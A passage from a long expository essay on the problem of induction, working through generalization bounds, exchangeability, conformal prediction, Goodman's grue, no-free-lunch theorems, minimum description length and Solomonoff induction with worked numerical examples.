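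where δ is the accepted risk that the sample was misleading. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a slightly more general version. The proof has three steps:

1. Take one rule, chosen in advance. Its observed error is an average of n independent results, and the expected value of that average is the true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, then applies. The probability that the observed error is too low by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).
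2. Allow each L-bit rule a failure probability of δ/2ᴸ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to this and solving for ε gives the square root above.
3. Add up the allowances. If no rule's string begins another's, the shares 1/2ᴸ add up to at most 1, so the probability that any rule at all breaks its limit is at most δ. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) uses the same argument.

The third step is there because people choose a rule after looking at the data, and if they have enough rules to choose from, some will fit by luck. Short rules get a tighter limit because there can't be many of them.

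For a rule of 1,000 bits and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.19 with 10,000 cases and 0.06 with 100,000. So if the rule got 5 per cent of 10,000 emails wrong, its true error is at most about 24 per cent. Nearly all of this margin comes from the rule's length, because L ln 2 is 693 and ln(1/δ) is only 3. Cutting the risk from one in twenty to one in a million would therefore barely change the result. With 10,000 cases, a rule of about 29,000 bits has a margin of 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the error.

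For a rule with no observed errors, the limit is lower, at 1 − e^(−(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n). For a 1,000-bit rule and 10,000 cases, it is about 0.07 instead of 0.19. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) gives a version of this limit.

If the new cases come from another distribution, the first step fails. The expected value of the observed error equals the true error only because old and new cases come from the same place. Suppose Russell's chicken has a ten-bit rule, "food every morning", which has been right on 1,000 mornings. At δ = 0.05, the theorem limits the rule's true error to about 1 per cent. That is the error rate on mornings drawn from the same distribution as the first 1,000, and the morning when the farmer comes to kill it is not one of those. (Mornings on a farm aren't independent either.)

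### Rules that fit their data exactly

Wilson applies this theorem to neural networks. The method is to train a network, measure its error on the training data, compress the file that stores it, and use the compressed size plus a small addition as L. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues did this in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) for image-recognition networks, which they trained from the start in a form that takes few bits. Using a tighter, related bound, they guaranteed an error of at most 58.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Guessing would get 90 per cent wrong, so the guarantee is meaningful, though loose. When they shuffled the pixels, the networks became harder to compress and the guarantee got worse.

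Neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new cases, which is called benign interpolation. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses at length a 2017 experiment that makes this puzzling. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on training pictures with random ones, and standard networks still fitted them almost perfectly, although there was nothing to learn. So a perfect fit is no evidence that a network has learned anything. The classical theory guarantees success when a method can choose only from a limited class of rules, and a method that can fit random labels isn't limited in that way.

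Wilson and others reply that networks prefer the simplest of the rules that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of rules, and say they know of no comparable theorem for a single rule. Which rules count as short also depends on the code used to describe them. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the problem look like a familiar principle of method.

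Sterkenburg and colleagues note in a footnote that the description-length theorem gives a tight bound only if the rules that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code. This is again an assumption about the problem, although the theorem looks like a counterexample because L belongs to a single rule.

Suppose a coin toss gives each of n examples one of two labels. A rule that reproduces all n labels is a lossless compression of them, so it takes at least n bits on average. Putting L = n into the limit for rules with no observed errors gives 50 per cent, the error rate of guessing, plus a small term for δ. So Wilson is right that this theorem doesn't promise better-than-chance prediction from random labels.

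Suppose the labels follow a short rule, except that one in ten is wrong at random. A rule that fits every label must also record which ones are wrong. That takes 0.469 bits per case, so the theorem's limit on the error rate stays at about 28 per cent or more however many cases there are. The best possible rule would be wrong 10 per cent of the time. If a network memorises the wrong labels and still does nearly that well, the length of its description doesn't explain why. One could apply the theorem to a shortened network that gets some training cases wrong, as Lotfi and colleagues do, but the guarantee then covers only that network.

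Sterkenburg and colleagues seem to me to have the stronger argument, though their remark about missing theorems is too strong. The theorem can certify a short rule once somebody has found one that fits, but it doesn't explain why such a rule should exist for photographs of cars and birds. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible explanations: that the world is simple, that people collect and label data in ways that make them simple, or that particular subjects such as natural images have helpful regularities. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, describe a similar limit. We can prove that a method's error on new cases will be close to its observed error, or that it will be able to fit the data, "but not both". They propose a version of Solomonoff's theory to fill the gap.

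This debate doesn't concern change over time. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the i.i.d. assumption a substantial assumption of the "uniformity of nature" and add that the puzzle doesn't concern it.

### When order carries no information

Observations are exchangeable if, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) puts it informally, the sequence is equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws have this property, and so do some dependent ones. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Each head makes another head more likely, because it suggests that the person picked the first coin. But sequences of the same length with the same number of heads are equally likely, whatever order the heads come in. More generally, according to *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007), averaging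 several distributions under which observations are independent keeps them exchangeable but usually makes them dependent.

Exchangeability rules out trends, seasons and cycles. If the six monthly kettle figures are exchangeable, all 720 orderings were equally probable, and the alternation between low and high sales is a coincidence.

In the 1930s the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for endless sequences, the two coins are the general case. If an infinite sequence of ones and zeros is exchangeable, its probabilities are the same as if someone had first drawn a number θ between 0 and 1 from some distribution and then made each symbol a one with probability θ, independently of the others. In symbols, any particular sequence of n symbols with k ones has probability

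∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ)

where μ is the distribution of θ. The sequence does have to be infinite. If we draw both pebbles from an urn with one white and one black, the two orders are equally probable, but no hidden θ could make two whites and two blacks both impossible.

This theorem appeals to people who are uneasy about unknown "true" probabilities because it starts from a judgement about order alone. Anyone who judges that the order of the symbols doesn't matter, however long the sequence, must forecast as if there were a fixed unknown chance with a prior over its values.

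Exchangeability doesn't determine that prior. Suppose it is uniform, so that every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. The integral then works out as k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. To get the probability that the next symbol is a one, divide the probability of the sequence with that extra one by the probability of the sequence so far:

[(k + 1)!(n − k)!/(n + 2)!] ÷ [k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!] = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

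This is the counting rule that gave a ninth 1 a probability of 9/10 after eight in a row. Other priors give other answers. If heads counts as 1, someone who initially thought the coin equally likely to be fair or two-headed would put the probability of a ninth 1 at about 0.998. Someone certain that the coin is fair would stay at 1/2 whatever happened. But as long as the prior doesn't rule out any range of values, the forecasts approach the actual long-run frequency as the record grows.

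Exchangeability also excludes the rival predictor that matched the counting rule for eight symbols and then swapped its probabilities. That predictor assigns probability 1/10 to eight ones followed by a zero, but only 1/360 to a zero followed by eight ones. It treats the ninth position differently from the first eight, whereas exchangeability assumes that reordering all nine symbols leaves the probability unchanged.

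### Patterns that last

Most records kept over time aren't exchangeable. Yesterday's weather, for example, is a better guide to today's than last March's is. Such records may still come from a stationary process, which has the same probabilities at every date. A stationary process is ergodic if a single record, continued long enough, shows every pattern as often as its probability implies. The machine that repeats its last symbol nine times in ten is both stationary and ergodic. The box of coins is stationary but not ergodic, because a record shows only the coin that someone took out. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998) point out in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* that this hardly matters for forecasting, because a stationary process that isn't ergodic is a mixture of ones that are.

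Under these assumptions, the next symbol may depend on the past in a very complicated way, and on symbols from long ago, as long as the form of that dependence stays the same. That is enough for universal compression methods, whose bits per symbol approach the lowest possible figure on every stationary ergodic process, without advance information about which process it is. One such method, prediction by partial matching, bases its probabilities on what followed similar stretches earlier in the record. Dębowski and Steifer (2020), in *Universal Coding and Prediction on Ergodic Martin-Löf Random Points*, proved that if a universal method never gives any symbol too small a probability, using it to guess each next symbol leads to a long-run error rate as low as guessing with the true probabilities. Prediction by partial matching meets that condition.

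This is probably the best theorem in support of the compression view. It shows that good compression produces good prediction for a very wide range of processes. But it concerns averages over an endless future, and it doesn't establish how long a record must be before the forecasts become good.

In the 1970s the information theorist Thomas Cover asked for something stronger. *On Sequential Estimation and Prediction for Discrete Time Series* (Morvai and Weiss, 2007) quotes his two questions, restated here in terms of rain. Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance of rain every day from all the days so far. Is there one method whose estimates approach the true chance for every stationary ergodic process, without large errors recurring? In the second question, the forecaster estimates the chance of rain on one fixed day, using more and more of the past before it. Do those estimates approach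 the true chance?

David Bailey showed in 1976 that the answer to the first question is no, and Boris Ryabko found a simpler argument in 1988. Bailey's proof had never appeared in print and Ryabko had only sketched his, so Györfi and colleagues published a short version. Donald Ornstein showed that the answer to the second question is yes.

In their construction, a climber moves on a ladder with rungs numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. From rung 0, the climber always goes to 1 and then to 2. From rung 2 upwards, each step is equally likely to go up one rung or back to 0. The forecaster sees only a label, zero or one, at each step. Rungs 0 and 1 are labelled zero, and the even rungs from 2 upwards are labelled one. The odd rungs from 3 upwards have labels chosen to defeat the forecaster's method.

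Suppose the climber reaches rung 20 for the first time. If the climber falls, the next label will be zero. If the climber goes up, it will be the label of rung 21, which has never appeared. So the true probability of a one is 0 if rung 21 is labeled zero and 1/2 if it is labeled one, and the record contains no information about which label it has. If the method tends to estimate below 1/4 at this point, rung 21 is labeled one. Otherwise it is labeled zero. Either way the method tends to be wrong by at least 1/4, and the same thing happens at higher rungs. Györfi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1/8, errors of this size never stop.

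Nothing about this process changes over time, and anyone who knew the labels could forecast it as well as possible. But situations with no precedent keep appearing as the record grows. They become very rare, because the climber takes about a million steps to reach rung 20 and about a thousand times as many to reach rung 30. The average error can therefore still go to zero. A large error is also unlikely at any given late date.

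Morvai and Weiss describe two ways around the result. One is to assume more, for instance that the influence of the distant past fades steadily. In that case, a method that looks for earlier occurrences of the most recent stretch of data converges at every step. The other is to forecast only at moments that the method chooses. Such a scheme works for every stationary ergodic process, but if the process has any lasting randomness, the times of its forecasts grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, which makes the scheme unusable in practice.

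### When the distribution drifts

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the early 2000s, puts a range around a forecast. Suppose the kettle seller had settled on a monthly forecast of 100 before January. The six misses through June, in order of size, were 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 and 4. If all seven months are exchangeable, July's miss is equally likely to have any rank among the seven, so with probability at least 6/7 it is no bigger than the largest of the first six. The range from 96 to 104 therefore has at least a 6/7 chance of containing July's sales. This holds even if 100 is a poor forecast, because bigger misses would have produced a wider range.

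The guarantee depends on July being exchangeable with the earlier months. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much of it survives when that is false. Their method gives old misses less weight, multiplying the weight by some number ρ below 1 for each step back in time. Suppose the observations are independent but their distribution drifts, and that over each step the probability of any event changes by at most ε. The chance that the range contains the next value then falls short of its target by at most

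2ε/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, a range meant to contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time will contain it at least 88 per cent of the time. If the drift is ten times as fast, the guarantee drops to 70 per cent. Lowering ρ to 0.9 would restore it to 88 per cent, but the old misses would carry so little weight that the range would have to be infinitely wide. After a sudden change, the shortfall is at most ρᵏ, where k is the number of observations since the change. With ρ = 0.99, that limit is 37 percentage points after 100 observations and 5 after 300.

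Barber and colleagues tried weighted conformal prediction on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states in the late 1990s. The ordinary method, aiming for 90 per cent, succeeded 85 per cent of the time and did badly for a long stretch in the middle, when the transfers became more erratic. The weighted version reached 89 per cent. When they shuffled the same records into random order, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary method reached 90 per cent, so the time order of the data had caused the failure.

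The general form of their bound holds for any data, but it is useful only if the change is small, and they write that anyone who uses the method is "implicitly assuming" this. They leave open whether one could tell from the data when the guarantee is likely to hold. A forecaster can try to estimate how fast the distribution has drifted, but ε also has to cover the step to the next observation. Using the past rate for that step assumes that the drift won't speed up.

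## Can data alone show which pattern will continue?

Any guarantee about future errors needs some assumption about what stays the same. In 1955 Nelson Goodman used an example about emeralds to argue that a record of the past, however long, can't show which assumption is right, or even which of the patterns in it will continue.

### Green and grue

Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green. Most people would expect the next one to be green too. Goodman made up a rival word, "grue". A stone is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. No stone has to change colour. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But anyone who concludes that all emeralds are grue must expect those first examined after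 the date to be blue.

The predictor that agreed with the counting rule for eight symbols and then swapped its probabilities is the same kind of rule, except that it changes at the ninth symbol instead of on a set date. We can make as many more such rules as we like by choosing other dates and colours.

Goodman's riddle remains even if we grant Hume's missing premise that the future will resemble the past. The future would resemble the past in one respect if emeralds stayed green and in another if they stayed grue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on induction gives a more everyday example: a 39-year-old has been under 40 on every birthday so far, but that is no reason to expect them to be under 40 on the next one.

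The natural objection to "grue", that its definition mentions a date, doesn't rule it out. Rudolf Carnap proposed in the 1940s that only words whose definitions name no particular time or place are fit for induction. The problem with this rule becomes clear if we define "bleen" the other way round, as blue if someone examines the stone before the date and green otherwise.

| | Someone examines it before the date | Nobody does |
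| --- | --- | --- |
| Green stone | grue | bleen |
| Blue stone | bleen | grue |

To people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words, we would have to explain that "green" means grue if someone examines the stone before the date and bleen otherwise. In their language, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. So whether a word passes Carnap's test depends on the vocabulary one starts with, not on the emeralds.

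A better objection is that a colour meter can tell green from blue without the date, while telling grue from bleen requires the date as well. This difference is real, but it comes from how the meter works and the assumption that it will keep working that way, neither of which is in the data in the notebook.

Goodman's answer was to look at the history of the words. People have used "green", or words that apply to the same things, in many earlier forecasts, and "grue" in hardly any, so Goodman called "green" better entrenched. If two conflicting hypotheses have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched words overrides the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, the full rule is that we may project a hypothesis if it has some supporting cases, no counterexamples and some cases left to examine, and if it overrides every hypothesis that conflicts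 with it. A new word can inherit entrenchment from an older one it derives from, so scientists can still add to their vocabulary. If two conflicting hypotheses are equally entrenched, we may project neither. This seems to be true of the kettles, since "steady" and "alternating" are both old words.

The main objection to entrenchment is that it makes a good forecast depend on how people happen to have talked. If a community had always spoken of grue, it would follow the same rule and expect blue emeralds, though the stones still in the ground would be no different. This would not have bothered Goodman much, because he thought Hume had shown that no deeper justification is possible for either induction or deduction. He thought all we can do is adjust our rules and our judgements about particular cases until they agree. Entrenchment is a plausible description of how people choose between hypotheses,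 but as a reason to expect a green emerald, it only adds more past data, about language.

### Counting the rules that fit

In the 1990s the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved what are called no-free-lunch theorems, which make a similar point by counting. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with three breakfasts of oatmeal, each tasty or not, which gives eight possible sequences. There are 128 methods for guessing each breakfast from the ones before it. For any method, each pattern of hits and misses comes from exactly one sequence, so every method gets all three guesses right in one sequence, one wrong in three, two wrong in three and all three wrong in one. "Always guess tasty" and "guess the opposite of yesterday" therefore do equally well across the eight sequences.

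Ebtekar and colleagues count the functions that fit the data in any finite problem. If a function gives each of n inputs one of k values, and we have seen its values at m inputs, the other n − m values could be anything, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. For any value we choose at one unseen input, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions agree with it. The functions that fit the data therefore split evenly among the k possible forecasts for that input.

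In their example, the inputs and the values are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The data are that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the question is where 0 goes. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and each of the 19 possible answers has 19¹⁵ of them behind it, about 15 quintillion. Most people would guess that f(x) = x and answer 0. But the cubic

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

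fits as well, because the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. (Arithmetic here wraps round, so that 19 counts as 0, 20 as 1, and so on.) At 0 the product is −352, which is 9 more than a multiple of 19, so the cubic gives 9.

The rule still fits if we multiply the product by any constant c from 0 to 18. Its value at 0 is then 9c, which takes each of the 19 values exactly once as c varies. So even if we allow only polynomials of degree three or less, for every possible answer there is one that fits the data and gives that answer. Leibniz made the same point to Bernoulli about the comet, but here we can count the curves.

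Whether counting rules favors the line over the cubic depends on which family we put the cubic in. There are only 361 straight lines but 130,321 polynomials up to the third degree, so if we compare those families, the theorem about short rules implies that a line that fits is less likely to be a fluke. But the cubic also belongs to a family of 361, the rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. In both families of 361, two of the points determine the rule, the third checks it, and exactly one rule passes.

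The family containing the cubic is rigged, since Ebtekar and colleagues built it to fit the data. They ask why it looks rigged when the family of lines doesn't, and the three data points don't show why. Someone could have chosen either family before seeing the data. If the true function is f(x) = x, the lines will predict new inputs well and the other family will predict them badly. The reverse holds if the true function is the cubic. Preferring low powers of x isn't safe in general either. The rule that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten is easy to state, but low-degree polynomials fit it very poorly.

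Testing on new data doesn't show which of the fitting functions will keep fitting. Suppose someone picks at random among the functions that fit 4, 8 and 11, tests the choice on three more inputs, and keeps picking until one passes. That function fits six inputs, but its values at the other 13 are as random as before.

### Hasn't experience shown which assumptions work?

People bring past experience to each new problem. Predictions based on straight lines and unchanging colours have worked well for them, and those based on rules like the cubic have not, so experience seems to support the usual preferences.

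Ebtekar and colleagues, who credit the point to Wolpert, reply that learning which assumptions work is another learning problem. Suppose you have met a hundred problems like the one above, and each time you learned that the whole function was f(x) = x. If we number the 19¹⁹ possible functions, the list of which function turned up in each problem is itself a function, from problem numbers to function numbers, so the earlier count applies to it. Among all the lists that match your hundred problems, each of the 19¹⁹ functions comes next equally often.

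Evolution doesn't solve this problem either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a vast population of creatures, each born with a function that maps each of the 19 numbers to one of the 19. Each day brings one input, and only creatures that return it unchanged survive. After 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has a function that returns those three inputs unchanged. If the population began with every function in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 gets through the fourth day, the rate expected by chance. Real life probably began with unequal numbers, since molecules form simple computing devices more readily than complicated ones. That could make the survivors do better than chance on simple problems, but the advantage would come from a bias that existed before selection began.

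Cross-validation is the standard way to let data choose between methods. It holds back part of the data, trains each candidate method on the rest, and adopts the one that best predicts the part held back. Anti-cross-validation adopts the one that predicts it worst. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) shows that in some situations anti-cross-validation beats random guessing while cross-validation does worse than guessing.

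A strategy that works best on past data can do worse on future data, as a pack of cards shows. Suppose we deal ten cards from a shuffled pack and seven are red. We can use cross-validation to choose between betting on the more common colour and betting on the less common one, by holding back each card in turn and predicting it from the other nine. Betting on the more common colour is right seven times out of ten, so we would choose red. But the 42 cards still in the pack are 19 red and 23 black, so red will be right for 45 per cent of them and black for 55 per cent. Someone who knows that a full pack has equal numbers of red and black cards would bet on black, but they could not have learned this from the ten cards alone.

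Some philosophers still defend the appeal to past success. James Van Cleve and David Papineau hold that an argument can harmlessly use the rule it defends, as long as its conclusion isn't among its premises. On this view, if induction is reliable, someone who reasons inductively from its past success gains a justified belief that it is reliable. But the opposite policy can be defended in the same way. A person who always expects the past to reverse can observe that this has nearly always failed and conclude, by the same policy, that it is about to start working. Papineau concedes that the argument won't move a sceptic and describes it as "not supposed to do very much". It does show that people who already trust induction are consistent.

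### Is counting every function alike neutral?

What seems the fairest way to assume nothing is to give each of the kⁿ functions the same probability, 1/kⁿ. This is equivalent to rolling a fair k-sided die separately for each of the n inputs. The rolls are independent, so any value at an unseen input has probability 1/k whatever the data were. The seen values therefore give no information about the unseen ones, and no lossless code could shorten a list of the unseen values on average.

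So using the uniform average means assuming that past and future are unrelated. This very strong assumption directly implies that all methods tie. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an early response to Schaffer by Rao and colleagues, who called this a universe "in which learning is impossible". They trace the same complaint back through Carnap to George Boole in 1854.

There is also more than one way to weight possibilities equally. After eight ones in a row, giving every sequence equal weight makes the probability of a ninth one 1/2. Giving every long-run frequency equal weight makes it 9/10, as in the counting rule. Wolpert points out that statistical physics has had enormous success with the first approach, and that the second would conflict with thousands of experiments. This is good evidence about physical systems like magnets, but it can't show that the first approach is the neutral choice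 for everything else, because that would rely on the kind of appeal to experience that the theorem about learning from earlier problems was meant to block.

Wolpert denies that the theorems depend on a uniform prior. He argues that the prior can vary too, and that if method A beats method B under some set of priors, A must do correspondingly worse than B under all the others. The methods then tie again when averaged evenly over all priors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the same worry applies to this even average over priors, and a short calculation confirms this. A method's expected error under a prior is a weighted sum of its errors on the individual functions. Averaging the weights evenly over all priors gives every function the same weight, so the result is the same as a uniform average over functions.

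A weaker theorem holds without any averaging. For any method that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. In the 19-value problem, for example, answering 0 is wrong if the cubic is the true function, and a method that always picks the cubic is right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this theorem and compare it to Hume's remark that a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. The theorem means that nobody can prove from the three data points alone that f(x) = x will hold at 0, but it gives no reason to think that 0 is as bad a guess as the other 18 values. Wolpert wrote in 1992 only that nobody can rule out a patternless universe by pure reasoning, which is much weaker than saying that no method is better than another.

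### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald mainly argue that the theorems are about the wrong kind of method. Many standard methods give no output unless the user supplies a model along with the data, such as a list of candidate rules or a prior. It makes little sense to ask whether such a method suits the world, but we can ask whether it does as well as the supplied model allows.

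Often someone can prove that it does. The commonest method in machine learning picks, from a list of candidate rules, the one that made the fewest errors on the data. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, whatever that distribution is, the expected error of the chosen rule on a new case exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most

√[ln(number of rules) / (2n)]

where n is the number of cases. With 361 rules and 1,000 cases this is about 5 percentage points. Now consider the opposite method, which picks the rule with the most errors. The same mathematics shows that it comes equally close to the worst rule on the list. To call the two equally justified, Sterkenburg and Grünwald write, "seems an aberration". They prove a similar result for cross-validation, which does nearly as well as the best of the methods it chooses between, while anti-cross-validation approaches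 the worst.

This is compatible with the tie in Wolpert's theorem. If there are very many inputs and two possible labels, all the rules on a short list are wrong about half the time for nearly every function, so it hardly matters which one a method picks. The choice matters when the list contains a rule that fits the world reasonably well, and the user needs some reason to think it does. The pack of cards doesn't contradict the result either, because each card dealt changes what is left, so the draws aren't independent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that the assumption of independent draws can be extended to stationary processes "but not much beyond".

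The argument seems right as far as it goes, and it improves on the blanket complaint that all forecasting rests on faith in the uniformity of nature. It draws on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who thought Hume had made a logical mistake. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. A forecast about emeralds might depend on an assumption about what gives the crystals their colour, and a forecast about kettles on an assumption about the habits of the shop's customers. People can argue about these assumptions one at a time, using evidence.

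That evidence will need assumptions of its own, so Hume's circle becomes a regress. Samir Okasha suggests that a regress may be less bad than a circle, and John Norton thinks that this one ends harmlessly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not persuaded, because they expect the chain of assumptions to lead quickly out of machine learning and back to the original problem of induction. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the same point about simplicity, arguing that a method can have a guarantee relative to its model, but that no model is guaranteed to work in every situation.

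Deep neural networks fit this account less well than older methods do. When a method chooses from a short list of candidate rules, anyone can read the list and dispute it. The rule a large network learns depends on its design and training, so it is much harder to identify the model that someone should defend.

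## Does choosing the shortest description justify a forecast?

A forecaster who doesn't want to defend a short list of candidate rules could admit every rule and charge each one for its length. In the late 1970s the statistician Jorma Rissanen built a practical method on this idea, minimum description length (MDL). It chooses the hypothesis that makes

length of the hypothesis + length of the data given the hypothesis

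as small as possible, counting both in bits. The second length falls as the hypothesis fits better, and the first is the price of that fit, as in Burfoot's contest between theories.

Vitányi and Li illustrate the sum in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2008) with ten points on a graph, nine of which lie exactly on a parabola. Suppose every number takes 10 bits to write down. The parabola needs three coefficients, plus two numbers to record the stray point, which makes 50 bits. A straight line through two of the points needs two coefficients and the heights of the other eight points, which makes 100 bits. A ninth-degree polynomial can pass through all ten points, but its ten coefficients also take 100 bits, so MDL picks the parabola.

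The kettle figures are a harder case. A rule of steady sales at 100 leaves errors of up to 4, while an alternating rule leaves errors of less than 2, and coding the smaller errors saves about 7 bits over the six months. But the owner must also state the size of the swing, which takes perhaps 4 bits, and that sales alternate. In a code with only two patterns, steady and alternating, naming either takes one bit. Alternation then gives the shorter description by about 3 bits, and the July forecast is 97. Another code might keep a one-bit name for "steady" and share the remaining names among a hundred other patterns. Naming alternation then takes about 7 bits more, so steady sales give the shorter description by 3 bits, and the forecast is 100. After five years of the same alternation, the smaller errors would save about 74 bits, and alternation would give the shorter description in both codes.

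People who use MDL choose a code to suit the problem. Vitányi and Li study an ideal version, in which both lengths are Kolmogorov complexities. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, and no general method can compute it. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) quotes Rissanen as saying that the role of this theory in his own work was "inspirational, only".

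Even the ideal version picks a single hypothesis, which isn't the best way to forecast. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and the evidence makes the first twice as probable as the second. Under the more probable hypothesis, the next toss has a 1/3 chance of heads. But the right forecast weights both hypotheses by their probabilities, which gives 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction averages the forecasts of every hypothesis in this way.

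### Every program as a forecaster

Solomonoff induction works as follows:

1. Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any other computer's programs once it has a translator. Treat each program as a predictor, which reads the symbols so far and gives probabilities for the next one.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−length), so that a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. This is the probability of typing that program by tossing a coin for each bit.
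3. Forecast with the weighted average of all the programs' probabilities.
4. When the next symbol arrives, multiply each program's weight by the probability it gave to that symbol, and rescale the weights to add up to one. This is Bayes's rule.

The counting rule for ones and zeros and its rival, which swaps the probabilities of one and zero at the ninth symbol, can represent the full list. Suppose that stating the swap takes five extra bits, so the counting rule starts with 32 times the weight. Both rules gave the same probabilities throughout a run of eight ones, so the ratio is still 32 to 1 afterwards and comes entirely from the starting weights. The forecast probability of a ninth one is (32 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1)/33, or 0.88. If a ninth one arrives, the ratio rises to 288 to 1.

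The method has a guarantee with a very short proof. The probability that the average gives to a record is a sum with one term for each program. One of those terms is w times the probability that a chosen rival gave the record, where w is the rival's starting weight, and none of the other terms is negative. So the average gives the record at least w times the rival's probability. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

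log loss of the average ≤ log loss of the rival − log₂ w

If a rival predictor has a 100-bit program, Solomonoff's predictor gives it a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and so loses at most 100 bits more than the rival does, whatever the symbols are and however many arrive. Over a million symbols, the extra loss is at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per symbol, which is negligible. But the guarantee is worthless over fifty ones and zeros, because a predictor that gives both symbols a probability of 1/2 every time loses only 50 bits in total, and so stays within 100 bits of every possible rival without learning anything.

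The guarantee also doesn't specify when the extra loss occurs. Russell's chicken might average the forecasts of two rules, "food every morning" and "food for 1,000 mornings, then none", where the second is ten bits longer. After 1,000 mornings the second rule still has about a thousandth of the weight. The chicken would then expect food the next morning with odds of about a thousand to one, and would lose about 10 bits when the farmer came to kill it. That loss is within the guaranteed limit, but the forecast gives the chicken no useful warning. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that any predictor with this guarantee must behave this way. To keep up with "food every morning" over an endless run, it has to let the probability of a change shrink towards zero.

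### Does compression almost always predict best?

A stronger result holds if the process producing the data is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of the squared differences between his predictor's probabilities and the true ones then stays within a fixed limit, however long the record runs. For a process whose shortest program has 100 bits, the limit is about 35. That allows about 140 forecasts whose probabilities are each off by a half, provided all the others match the true probabilities.

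Vitányi and Li describe an endless string of decimal digits in which the digits of π alternate with random digits. Solomonoff's predictor eventually assigns each random digit a probability of 1/10 and the correct digit of π a probability close to 1.

Vitányi and Li then ask whether a forecaster needs the whole average or could rely on the shortest program alone. The forecaster would try each possible continuation of the record and choose the one that adds the fewest bits to the shortest program. They conclude that compression is "almost always the best strategy" for prediction. The theorem behind this conclusion holds if a computable process generates the data and the record is typical of that process, meaning that it passes every computable test of randomness. The record must also grow without limit while the stretch to be forecast keeps a fixed length.

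Even then, the added program length matches the true probability only up to a constant number of bits. This is a serious weakness for short forecasts, since probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 differ by only about 3 bits. Vitányi and Li suggest comparing longer continuations, so that the constant matters less. If the record isn't typical, the shortest program can give wrong forecasts where the full average would not. "Almost always" therefore refers to sequences that one assumed process could produce, not to most of the situations forecasters face.

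Some supporters believe that this theory settles Hume's problem. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) quotes the claim in Li and Vitányi's textbook that the proposal "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution". If so, compression would let us forecast without assuming that nature is uniform. This is partly right, because the process doesn't have to be stationary, let alone exchangeable. It can have trends and seasons, and every emerald found from 2050 on can be blue, as long as a program can compute the pattern.

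But the theorem still assumes that one computable law covers both the observed symbols and the later ones. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, nature is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians face. Nature may be computable all the same, but the length of the law is a bigger difficulty. A process that changes its behaviour on a thousand unrelated dates is computable, but its program has to contain the dates, which could take tens of thousands of bits. The limit on the total error grows in proportion to the program's length and may exceed anything a forecaster could lose in practice. So Solomonoff's theorem doesn't assume that things stay the same, but its limit is useful only if the way they change has a short description.

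### Putnam's diagonal argument

One can also read Solomonoff's method without assuming anything about nature. Forecasters can only use methods they can carry out, and those are plausibly the computable ones. The average over all computable predictors does nearly as well as each of them on every sequence, so if it were usable, it would succeed whenever any usable method did. Sterkenburg compares this hope to an earlier one held by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who tried to defend induction as a method that works if any method does.

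In 1963, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the possibility of a universal method of induction. He was responding to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a logic of induction. Putnam held that a universal method should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method meets both conditions.

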